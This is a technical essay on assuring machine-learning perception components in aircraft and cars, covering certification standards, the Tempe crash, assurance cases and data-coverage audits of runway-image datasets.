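Suppose two teams follow every step of the W-shaped process with the same data but start training from different random weights. Their networks will agree on most images but fail on different ones. If both networks pass the same thresholds, the records support them equally, even if one fails on the runway where the aircraft lands every day.

Critics made this objection to process standards long before machine learning. The A330 accident illustrates it, since a wrong requirement passed through the strictest process of the day. For conventional software, regulators can at least cite decades of service in which programs developed to level A have rarely caused accidents. This is indirect evidence that the process works, and learning assurance has no comparable service record.

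SAE International and EUROCAE reply that their draft does not rely on the process alone. The usual hazard analysis still covers the whole system, and the draft does not apply if that analysis results in a level above DAL C. The draft prohibits models from learning in service and requires more evidence where a failure would be more severe. They describe the approach as performance-based because safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

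The last point improves on a pure process standard because each of the two teams would have to measure the network it built. But the presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Whether a network that is wrong on one image in a thousand counts as correct depends on the chosen error threshold, which has to follow from the hazard. The target for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 representative flight hours without a failure, far more than a development programme is likely to fly.

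Until there is better evidence, the limit at DAL C is the stronger part of the reply. If the process lets a bad network through, the consequences should be no worse than major. For a runway display, that classification depends on pilots noticing when the outline doesn't match the real runway. No step of the W-shaped process tests whether they will. EASA covers this in separate guidance on human factors, and the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 excludes human factors from its scope.

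## Unsafe without a fault: automotive standards and the assurance case

Aviation regulators treat a bad network mainly as an error that the development process should have caught. The car industry has a separate concept, performance insufficiency, for a component that works exactly as its developers built it and still causes harm. Two of the industry's main safety standards deal with such cases. They set few numerical requirements, so manufacturers must rely mostly on their own written argument that the vehicle is safe.

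### Faults and insufficiencies

A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a cracked solder joint or a line of code that departs from its design. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a component can do that leads to harm even though the component has no fault. The limit matters only under what the standards call a triggering condition, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains. For example, a radar with a range of 150 m is sufficient until the car meets something it needs to detect at 200 m. For a learned estimator, the typical limit is its detection rate, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) also uses as its example.

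Suppose the landing camera's network reports the runway 20 m to the left of where it is. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Radiation has flipped a bit in the memory that holds one of the weights. This is a fault.
- All the weights have their intended values, but low sun on a wet taxiway makes it look like a runway. This is a performance insufficiency, and the low sun and wet surface are its triggering condition.
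- The airport has closed the runway for repairs and opened a temporary strip beside it. The network marks the closed runway, because nobody wrote a requirement about temporary strips. ISO, the international standards body, calls this an insufficiency of specification.

Running the network on two computers protects against the flipped bit, since the same bit is very unlikely to flip in both. It doesn't help with the wet taxiway, because two copies of one network make the same mistake on the same image. In these terms, the false spikes on Qantas Flight 72 came from a fault, and the algorithm that mishandled them had an insufficiency of specification.

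The two kinds of insufficiency are hard to tell apart in a network. If the training images contain no wet taxiways, one engineer may say that the network lacks a capability, and another that the data, which stand in for a specification, are incomplete. ISO's definitions don't settle such cases. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds the definitions circular, because ISO defines insufficiencies by the hazardous behaviour they contribute to and describes hazardous behaviour as the result of insufficiencies. A team can therefore list suspected insufficiencies in advance but can confirm one only by finding a situation in which it contributes to hazardous behaviour.

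### How three standards divide the work

ISO 26262, the source of the ASIL ratings, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It rests on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, or SOTIF, 2022) covers the hazards that remain when that assumption is wrong. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, and ISO names machine learning as a particular concern. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI elements and also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a network that tunes an engine.

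| Standard | Source of the hazard | Example in an emergency braking system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Random hardware faults and systematic faults | A short circuit applies the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiencies of specification or performance, foreseeable misuse | The camera cannot see a pedestrian against low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both of the above, where they arise in an AI element | The training images contain too few children |

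ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For each known hazardous scenario, the developers redesign the system, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. For those they never find, they need statistical evidence that vehicles will rarely encounter them.

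The picture of a shrinking set of unknown hazards can mislead because, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out, the size of each area in ISO's diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team could eliminate a hundred rare scenarios and leave one that every car encounters weekly. Birkemeyer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, notes that the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the residual risk but contains no method for measuring the size of the hazardous set. Much therefore depends on the evidence from miles driven, which has its own problems.

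The division of work can also lead a careless team to overlook a risk. Under ISO 26262, a hazard that scores too low for any ASIL is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On an ordinary road beside a motorway, the system wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers to steer. The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability together give QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the residual risk, because injuries are possible and drivers cannot always prevent them.

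Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements for the network that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. It must be right at least 99 per cent of the time, make at most one false classification in ten hours, and compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and an accuracy of 99 per cent would allow 1,800 errors, so the hourly limit is far stricter. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. The example target for the whole system is one undesired event per million kilometres, so the driver and the other safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 errors. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept, but it shows how easily requirements that are plausible separately can be inconsistent with each other.

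### From safety requirement to evidence: a stop-sign detector

ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for one set of detailed requirements to suit them all. The specification therefore centres on an assurance argument that each project team writes for its own system. The lifecycle begins with safety requirements for the AI system and continues through design, data, training, verification and safety analysis to monitoring in service. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it returns to an earlier one.

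Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a traffic-sign detector through one pass of this cycle for the British Standards Institution. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From that number, the braking distance and the camera's frame rate, the system's architects derive three requirements:

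- The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none in more than 99 per cent of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

A requirement per frame is easy to test, but meeting it does not guarantee that the detector stays within the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. A car at 20 m/s covers the last 80 m in four seconds, which is 40 frames at ten frames a second. A detector that misses two frames of every sign meets the 95 per cent requirement, and the car always stops. A detector that misses one sign in twenty in all 40 frames, and finds the rest in every frame, also meets the requirement, but the car drives through the missed signs. This second pattern is plausible because a network tends to repeat its error on similar images. The requirement on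 false detections has a similar weakness. An error rate of 1 per cent at ten frames a second produces one phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the software that decides when to brake has to wait for several detections in a row.

Next, the team translates the requirements into a measure that machine-learning engineers use, requiring a mean average precision of at least 0.90. It combines the share of real signs the detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5.

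Hawkins warns that the team must justify this translation. A predicted box centred on the sign, with 71 per cent of its true width and height, has an overlap of 0.71², or about 0.5, so the detection passes. But if the software judges distance by apparent size, it will place a sign that is 80 m away at about 113 m, when the requirement allowed an error of only 1.2 m. Hawkins asks the team to show that boxes with too little overlap also break the distance limit. The safety claim depends on the converse, that every box which breaks the distance limit has too little overlap, and the shrunken box is a counterexample.

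The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Among other requirements, the data must therefore be representative of images from the vehicle's own camera, contain only signs found on British roads, have equal numbers of each sign, and include examples of every viable combination of conditions.

The available data are about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken on German roads with a different camera. The team checks that the two cameras perform comparably, removes signs that Britain does not use and merges rare wildlife warnings into one class. The data still lack many British signs, because the British regulations prescribe several hundred. The listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 signs would take more than 74,000 images, before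 setting any aside for testing. The team adds synthetic rain, fog and glare to fill some of the gaps.

The team starts from a network already used in an autonomous truck and trains many candidates. It discards those that miss the requirements on a held-back fifth of the images, then chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then assemble the verification images, with extra examples of extreme and combined conditions. The chosen network's precision stays above 0.90 at artificial haze levels up to 0.5.

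To use this result, the team has to know what a haze level of 0.5 looks like on a road. The requirement classes fog as none, low, medium or high, but Hawkins does not match those words to the artificial scale. The stated aim is for the network to detect stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example includes no measurements of drivers. If 0.5 corresponds to medium fog, the team can improve the network or ask the vehicle's designers to restrict its use to thinner fog, in which case the vehicle would need a way to recognise when the fog is too thick.

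### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software computed. The crash happened before ISO published any version of ISO 21448, so it is a fair test of whether the standard's concept of a system that is unsafe without a fault fits a real crash.

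The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 m away. The software classified each object and then predicted its path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane, and treated objects of class "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software no longer used its earlier positions.

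| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
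| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. A classical filter that tracked only position and velocity, regardless of object type, should have detected her sideways movement within a second or so, but Uber's software kept discarding the measurements that would have revealed it. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

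The car still had enough time to stop when the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so a stop from 44.6 mph would take about 42 m. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 m from the point of impact. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

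The software then did nothing for another second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. If it had immediately braked at the permitted maximum, and the brakes had responded at once, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

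None of this was a malfunction, so an analysis confined to faults would not have found it. The software reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. The unstable classification fits the definition of a performance insufficiency. Discarding the earlier positions was a design decision, and so was the delay. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which closely matches ISO's definition of an insufficiency of specification.

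The distinction between known and unknown scenarios fits this crash less well. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times without a crash of this kind. Yet the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. People crossing that road were an unknown scenario only because Uber's developers had not provided for them. The NTSB criticised how the company managed limitations it should have expected.

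ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, which played a large part in Tempe. While the car was moving, the safety operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber could have checked its recordings of operators but rarely did, and it had cut the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because its own radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

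After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version, which classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This shows that the sensors had supplied enough information for the software to do so, but it does not isolate the effect of keeping the positions, because that version contained other changes.

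### Assurance cases and their notation

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when safety is its only subject. It is meant to make people state and support claims such as "the path prediction is safe when the class of an object changes." Uber had no document that required anyone to state and support that claim.

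Many teams draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold goals, which are claims that are either true or false. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller claims add up to a larger one. Circles hold solutions, the notation's name for evidence. Other shapes mark context, assumptions and justifications. In words, one branch for the stop-sign detector might read:

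- Goal: the detector meets its precision requirement throughout its ODD.
- Context: the ODD includes the listed levels of rain, fog and glare.
- Strategy: argue separately for each condition.
- Sub-goal: the detector meets the requirement in fog.
- Assumption: artificial haze affects the network as real fog does.
- Solution: the haze test, passed up to level 0.5.

The diagram gives a reviewer a specific sentence to dispute, though the assumption may still be false. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes a model argument for supervised learning. Its draft also has "assurance claim points", places where the author attaches a further argument for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

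Hawkins and other researchers at York published a method for building such arguments in 2021, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for that part. The stop-sign example follows much the same order. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest public application, a safety case for SMIRK, which is an automatic emergency braking demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, and a network classifies the object as a pedestrian or not from the camera image.

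| AMLAS stage | Claim to support | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirements given to the learned component are the right ones | Recognise pedestrians on a collision course, and do not brake for other objects |
| Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture them | Targets for missed pedestrians, false alarms, position and speed |
| Data | The data are sufficient for those requirements | Images generated in the simulator |
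| Learning | The development process produced a suitable model | A standard object detector, retrained |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on independent data | Separate test images, with results split by groups such as children |
| Deployment | It still meets them inside the whole system | Braking scenarios in the simulator, with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs |

SMIRK's requirements avoid one weakness of the stop-sign example. The network must recognise 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 m. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it must also miss a pedestrian no more than once. Meeting the first requirement does not guarantee meeting the second. If the network missed 7 per cent of images independently, it would miss two or more out of five in about 4 per cent of sequences, four times the permitted share. It would need a miss rate of about 3 per cent to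 comply. A network whose misses all fell on the same few pedestrians could also meet the first requirement and fail the second.

The assurance case is complete for a deliberately tiny, simulated operational design domain (ODD), and it covers only the learned component, not a whole car. Borg and colleagues published the system and the argument so that others could examine them. No manufacturer has released a comparable case for a learned component in a production car, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method works in a real ODD.

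### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long objected that a team told to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the case had missed the fire hazard, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

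A team that has trained many candidates for a learned component can nearly always find a metric on which one of them passes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) warn in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* that the assurance case can also go out of date when the surroundings change. They propose recalculating confidence in an automated parking system while it drives, and use decision trees to learn the limits of its ODD from simulations. One learned rule for driving in rain at speed puts fog values up to about 2,600 inside the ODD and higher values outside it. They define fog by visibility in metres, so the rule as written permits driving in thick fog and forbids it in clearer air. A confidence figure computed from such a rule would look rigorous, and only a sceptical reader would notice the problem.

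Defenders of assurance cases answer that the team should record the doubts as well as the claims. A defeater, in their terms, is a reason why a claim might be false. For the haze test, a defeater might be that real fog, unlike artificial haze, also blurs headlights and wets the lens. The team must then rebut it with further evidence or leave it visible as a remaining doubt. This works only if somebody wants to find defeaters, which is the argument for independent review. Formal independence is not enough, however, since the Nimrod case had an independent adviser and Haddon-Cave criticised that company as well.

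UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, addresses the problem with long lists of prompts, which are topics that a safety case must either cover or justify leaving out. Koopman and Widen note that these lists push whoever writes the case to consider exceptional conditions in the ODD. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, so this is not a disinterested opinion. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. Under ISO 26262, manufacturers usually judge each hazard separately, so many small risks could add up to a large one unnoticed. However, UL 4600 leaves the writer of the case to define how safe is safe enough.

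Prompts are probably the most useful reply for a crash like the one in Tempe, since a list that mentions pedestrians away from crosswalks makes their omission hard to overlook. But prompts only cover conditions that somebody has already thought of. For other conditions, the assurance case still relies on testing and on reports from vehicles in service.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

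Who reads the assurance case depends on where the manufacturer sells the car. In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes if a vehicle does not comply or has a safety defect. No federal standard tests whether a network recognises pedestrians. Koopman and Widen describe the federal standards as specific tests of specific features, mainly of conventional vehicles.

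American oversight of learned components therefore relies mostly on defects that become visible on the road. In one case that Koopman and Widen cite, a driver-assistance system was involved in at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death, before NHTSA's investigation led to a recall. The recall was based on the pattern of crashes because investigators had no single reproducible defect to point to. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that companies be required to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate them.

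European authorities examine vehicles before approving them, so they need rules to examine them against. The European Union has regulated fully automated vehicles since 2022, limiting approvals to small series and requiring authorities to audit the manufacturer's safety management. The United Nations body that writes the vehicle regulations used in Europe, Japan and many other countries has a narrower rule, Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping. It has also prepared a general regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled the vote for June 2026. Countries have about six months to object after a new regulation is adopted, so the general regulation could not take effect before early 2027.

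The draft requires a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and report on how its vehicles perform in service. The authority assesses the case and checks parts of it with its own tests on tracks and roads. A parallel text serves countries with self-certification, including the United States, which would have to turn it into national law before it became binding there.

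Neither text sets a permissible error rate for a perception network. An assessor of the stop-sign case would have to decide whether 52,000 German photographs, some with artificial rain, adequately represent British roads.

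## Coverage: showing that the data and tests span the operating conditions

A coverage argument must list the conditions the system will meet, usually as parameters with ranges, and show that the data and tests span them. For example, an assessor deciding whether German photographs represent British roads needs a list of the conditions on British roads and a way to compare the photographs with it. For a camera that looks for runways, much of this work is counting, which can show coverage only of the parameters on the list.

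### Operational domain, ODD and training distribution

The ODD refines the whole system's operational domain for the learned part, and EASA expects it to specify a distribution as well as a range for each parameter. For example, the ODD of a landing system's camera network might be limited to daytime, while the whole system can also operate at night because it has a radio receiver. In exceptional cases, EASA allows a few of the ODD's ranges to be wider than those of the operational domain if this improves the network.

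The training distribution is the process that produced the training images, and it may match neither domain. If the ODD includes light rain but the team photographed only dry runways, an image taken in light rain is inside the ODD but out of distribution. If the ODD stops at 5.5 km but the team trained on images from up to 8 km away, an image from 7 km is in distribution but outside the ODD. Whether an image is inside the ODD or in distribution doesn't settle whether the network's answer is right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that a network can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

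### Completeness and representativeness

EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the entire ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the real inputs. Improving one of these properties can easily worsen the other.

Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs in 0.1 per cent of approaches. A representative set of 10,000 images contains ten such images, too few for training or testing. The team adds 990 more, which raises the condition's share of the set to 9 per cent. If the network is wrong on 20 per cent of these images and on 1 per cent of all others, its error rate is about 1.0 per cent in service but 2.7 per cent on the enlarged set. The team can correct for this by measuring the error rate in each condition separately and weighting the results by how often the condition occurs. This requires knowing those frequencies, and EASA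 names the lack of reliable information about them as one of the main difficulties.

Two versions of LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public set of runway images, use different sampling distributions. The original *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) adds normally distributed noise to the centre of each parameter's range, so most of its images show an aircraft near the middle of the approach path, as one would expect in service. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) draws every value uniformly from its range, so it contains far more steep and off-centre approaches than an airline pilot would fly. Neither set's proportions come from recorded flights.

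### A specification for runway images

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the first version of LARD to show how to turn an ODD into requirements on images. It starts with the aircraft's pose, its position and orientation relative to the runway. The last column of the table divides each range into five equal bins for counting.

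| Pose parameter | Range | Width of one bin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 1.1 km |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | 0.32° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | 1.6° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | 4° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | 1.6° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | 4° |

Projecting the runway's corners through the camera's geometry gives the runway's position and size in the image for each pose. The aiming point lies 300 m beyond the threshold, where the runway begins. With the example camera, the near edge of a 45 m wide runway is between 9 and 11 pixels wide throughout the farthest distance bin. In the nearest bin, its width grows from 48 pixels at the far end to 450 pixels when the aircraft is 100 m from the threshold. Bins of equal distance therefore group very different images together when the aircraft is lowest, so a team would do better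 to define the bins by apparent width. Ducoffe and colleagues noticed that their set contained few large runways and recommended further investigation.

The pose ranges also conflict with the requirement that the whole runway be visible. At 0.08 nautical miles from the aiming point, the aircraft is already about 150 m past the threshold, so a forward-facing camera cannot see all four runway corners. The ranges in LARD 2.0 end 280 m before the threshold.

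Cappi and colleagues restricted lighting to clear daylight because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. They then applied this restriction to the ODD of the whole system. They later added a flight simulator that can render both.

For markings and surroundings, they sort what an image shows by how much a person would rely on it. The runway's outline and main markings are essential. Tyre marks and the control tower may help, but the network must cope without them. The colour of the vegetation should make no difference. A further list holds features that rule a runway out, such as the central barrier of a motorway. Applied to the landing network, this leads to a specification along the following lines:

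- The images span the six pose ranges, in bins based on the runway's apparent size.
- Brightness and contrast span what the aircraft's camera records in clear daylight.
- Every runway has the standard stripes at its threshold, and some runways have no tyre marks.
- The surroundings include grass, snow, water and buildings, so that none of them predicts a runway.
- Some images show motorways and taxiways.
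- Each label gives the pixel positions of the four corners, computed from surveyed coordinates.

To meet the last requirement, Bougacha and colleagues had to measure the runway corners again in every image source. The public database of corners was typically wrong by a few metres, and each source placed the same runway slightly differently.

### Counting combinations

EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes and counting the images in each as one way to check completeness. Six parameters with five bins each give 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. Adding four kinds of lighting and three kinds of surface would raise the number to 187,500.

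Software testers often reduce the number of tests by covering only pairs of values. Six parameters with five bins each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of bins, for a total of 375 combinations. One image covers 15 of these, and a known arrangement of 25 images covers all 375 exactly once. A team could therefore report complete pairwise coverage of the approach with 25 images.

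Those 25 images would leave 15,600 of the 15,625 full combinations empty, and they would cover only 500 of the 2,500 combinations of three bins. If the network fails only when the aircraft is far away, banked hard to the left and below the normal path, the tests have a one in five chance of including that case. Pairwise testing works well for conventional software because many of its faults depend on only one or two settings. Nobody has established that this is also true of networks that process images, in which every pixel can affect the result.

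Full coverage is difficult even with many images. LARD 2.0 has nearly 980 runways, with 30 poses planned for each, or about 29,400 poses in total. If each pose were equally likely to fall in any of 15,625 boxes, about 15 per cent of the boxes would be empty. Most of the others would contain only one or two runways, which is little evidence of how the network handles that pose at other airports.

### An audit of LARD

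Dario and colleagues checked the original LARD training images against the written ODD. Of 12,212 synthetic images, only 7,868, or about 64 per cent, were inside it. The check covered only the six pose parameters, since LARD does not record weather or lighting for each image. At most about 64 per cent of the images can therefore meet every condition in the ODD.

Dario and colleagues do not explain why so many images were out of range. The sampling method may partly explain it, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If each parameter independently left its range in only 7 per cent of images, all six would be within range in about 65 per cent of images (0.93⁶).

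Earlier quality checks had not revealed the images outside the ODD. Ducoffe and colleagues, and Cappi and colleagues, each plotted the aircraft positions and found that they spanned the whole approach cone. Such a plot can reveal empty regions, but it does not count the images outside the cone or show the aircraft's orientation. The draft ARP6983/ED-324 standard calls for tracing from the ODD to the data and from the data back to the ODD, and the second trace would have found the stray images.

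The result also depends on which version of the ODD the auditor uses. For example, an image with a yaw of 15° is outside the range Dario and colleagues applied but inside the range in LARD 2.0, which allows at least 18.5° at every distance.

Images from outside the ODD need not harm training. Bougacha and colleagues trained one network only on runways inside the ODD and another that also learned from runways just beyond its limits. The second network found 95 per cent of the runways just beyond the limits, compared with 57 per cent for the first. Its average precision inside the ODD was lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.70, mainly because the scoring counted each runway it found beyond the limits as a false detection. When the scoring no longer penalised those detections, the two networks scored 0.70 and 0.69. Images from outside the ODD do more harm in a test set, because the measured error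 rate then applies to a different domain from the one in the safety argument.

### Splitting the data by runway

After removing the stray images, Dario and colleagues put all images of each runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway are too similar to split between the two. The training set contained 6,410 images of 22 runways, and the validation set contained 1,458 images of five.

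The number of runways matters much more than the number of images for conclusions about new airports. Suppose a network fails on one runway in ten, perhaps because of an unusual surface. The chance that none of five randomly chosen runways has this problem is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, however many images there are of each. With the 79 runways of LARD's synthetic test set, the chance falls to about 0.02 per cent.

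Even a split by runway can leak information from the training set into the validation set. Pilots and air traffic controllers treat the two ends of a strip as separate runways, so the original LARD has 32 training runways at 16 airports with one strip each. One end of a strip could be in the training set and the other in the validation set, although both have the same surface and much the same surroundings. Bougacha and colleagues avoid this by assigning whole airports, about half to training and half to testing.

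### Counting neurons instead of conditions

Structural coverage, a second way to measure tests, comes from conventional software and does not depend on a list of operating conditions. It is the share of a program's parts that the tests have exercised. The simplest version counts statements. At DAL A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A single image executes practically all of a network's code, so researchers looked for something else to count.

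*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring coverage as the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The accompanying program altered images until several networks disagreed about them, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had missed. As evidence that the measure is informative, the paper reports that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58 to 84 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

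Later experiments were less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can be enough for almost 100 per cent coverage, and that unusual inputs can still reveal new behaviour after coverage is complete. The contrast with the digit experiment suggests that coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited link between a test set's coverage and a network's ability to withstand disturbed inputs. If that is right, high coverage is weak evidence of safety.

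A plausible reason for these results is that activating a neuron once does not test whether later layers use its output correctly in different scenes. For example, a neuron that responds to bright parallel stripes may be active for both a runway threshold and a pedestrian crossing. The network's output depends on the combination of active neurons, and even 100 neurons that are either on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations.

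Supporters of the approach responded with finer measures. One divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and requires the tests to reach every section. Another imitates the DAL A criterion by checking whether a change in one neuron alone can change a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates several such measures and applies it to networks including TaxiNet, which uses camera images to help an aircraft follow a taxiway. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies the approach by comparison with code, arguing that tests that execute more statements are more likely to find a fault. Finer measures are harder to satisfy, but the comparison remains weak because a network's errors are not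 located in particular neurons the way a programming error is located in a statement.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA needed methods that applicants could use, and the European Union funded the MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval) from May 2022 to May 2024 to find them. A French testing laboratory, an Airbus subsidiary and a software company carried out the project for about €1.5 million. In their closing presentation (EASA, 2024), they reported finding more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness. They selected about 20 for testing, and most of these were not ready to use.

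One method projects a dataset onto two dimensions and looks for gaps. Researchers applied it to photographs of aircraft damage, before and after adding altered copies of the images. The points became denser, which they interpreted as better completeness, but covered a smaller area, which they interpreted as worse representativeness. A two-dimensional picture of high-dimensional data is weak evidence for either conclusion. The researchers also applied the method to the tables behind a collision-avoidance system, which are complete by construction, and found the data so unbalanced that they questioned whether it was representative.

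A more direct method searches for combinations of conditions that are missing from the data. For example, it could report that a dataset has images of dusk, wet runways and crosswinds, but none with all three. It works best with a few parameters that have distinct values, and the result depends on how many images the user requires for each combination. The researchers tried it mostly on simple practice datasets.

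They also tried using neuron coverage to assess data for the aircraft-damage network. Adding the altered copies did not change the network's pattern of activity, so they concluded that it was learning nothing from the copies. This is a more modest use of neuron coverage than measuring whether testing is sufficient, and it requires access to the network's internals.

Simple counts could reveal gaps in coverage just as well. The damage dataset had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, and its test set had three strikes. The target detection rate was above 95 per cent, but a network that detects only 80 per cent of lightning strikes would still have a 51 per cent chance of finding all three.

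The researchers concluded that each combination of task and dataset needs its own assessment method, and that software tools can direct experts to suspicious data but cannot replace the experts. An applicant can therefore choose and defend a method, but there is no standard score that a dataset must reach.

### Conditions nobody listed

All of these counts depend on parameters someone chose or data someone collected. Suppose the team fills all 15,625 boxes, but every image shows fresh paint. If paint wear also matters and has five levels, there are 78,125 boxes and the team has filled only a fifth of them, though it would still report 100 per cent coverage. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it seems to be inside the ODD only because the ODD's description lacks a parameter. ISO 21448 classes such conditions as unknown scenarios.

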